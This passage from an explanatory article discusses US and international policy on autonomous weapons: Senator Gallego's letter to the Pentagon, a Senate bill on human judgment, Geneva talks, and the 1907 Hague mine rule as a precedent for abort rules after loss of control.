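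Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that a fast rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would weaken existing safeguards. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June and asked for answers by 26 June. The safeguards he listed included limits on where autonomous weapons can operate and the ability to terminate their attacks. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, and that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace as a result. Resistance to interference therefore matters for strategic reasons as well as for the safety of people near a target.

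Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

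That wording does not settle what happens when the link is lost. A commander who sets limits before launch might count as exercising responsibility even if nobody can recall the weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The bill's reporting rules might be more useful in practice. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress, which could produce some of the missing evidence about failed aborts. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it.

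Meanwhile the Pentagon was moving ahead with its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the 30 November memo set a deadline of 4 December for sending implementation guidance to the forces, and that officials were to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of the month. Units could therefore be planning for more autonomous weapons before the public knows which lost-link rules apply.

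### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts works by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. An onboard abort rule can enforce most of these limits without a communications link, but the limits do not give anyone a way to recall the weapon after launch.

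A treaty could go further, and the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines is a precedent. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target. The mine rule is an onboard abort rule that takes effect after the loss of human control, and engineers could meet it without a radio. An hour would be far too long for an FPV drone, but negotiators could set a different limit for each kind of weapon.

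States have not yet agreed to negotiate such a rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the convention's review conference extended the experts' work without giving them a mandate to negotiate a treaty.
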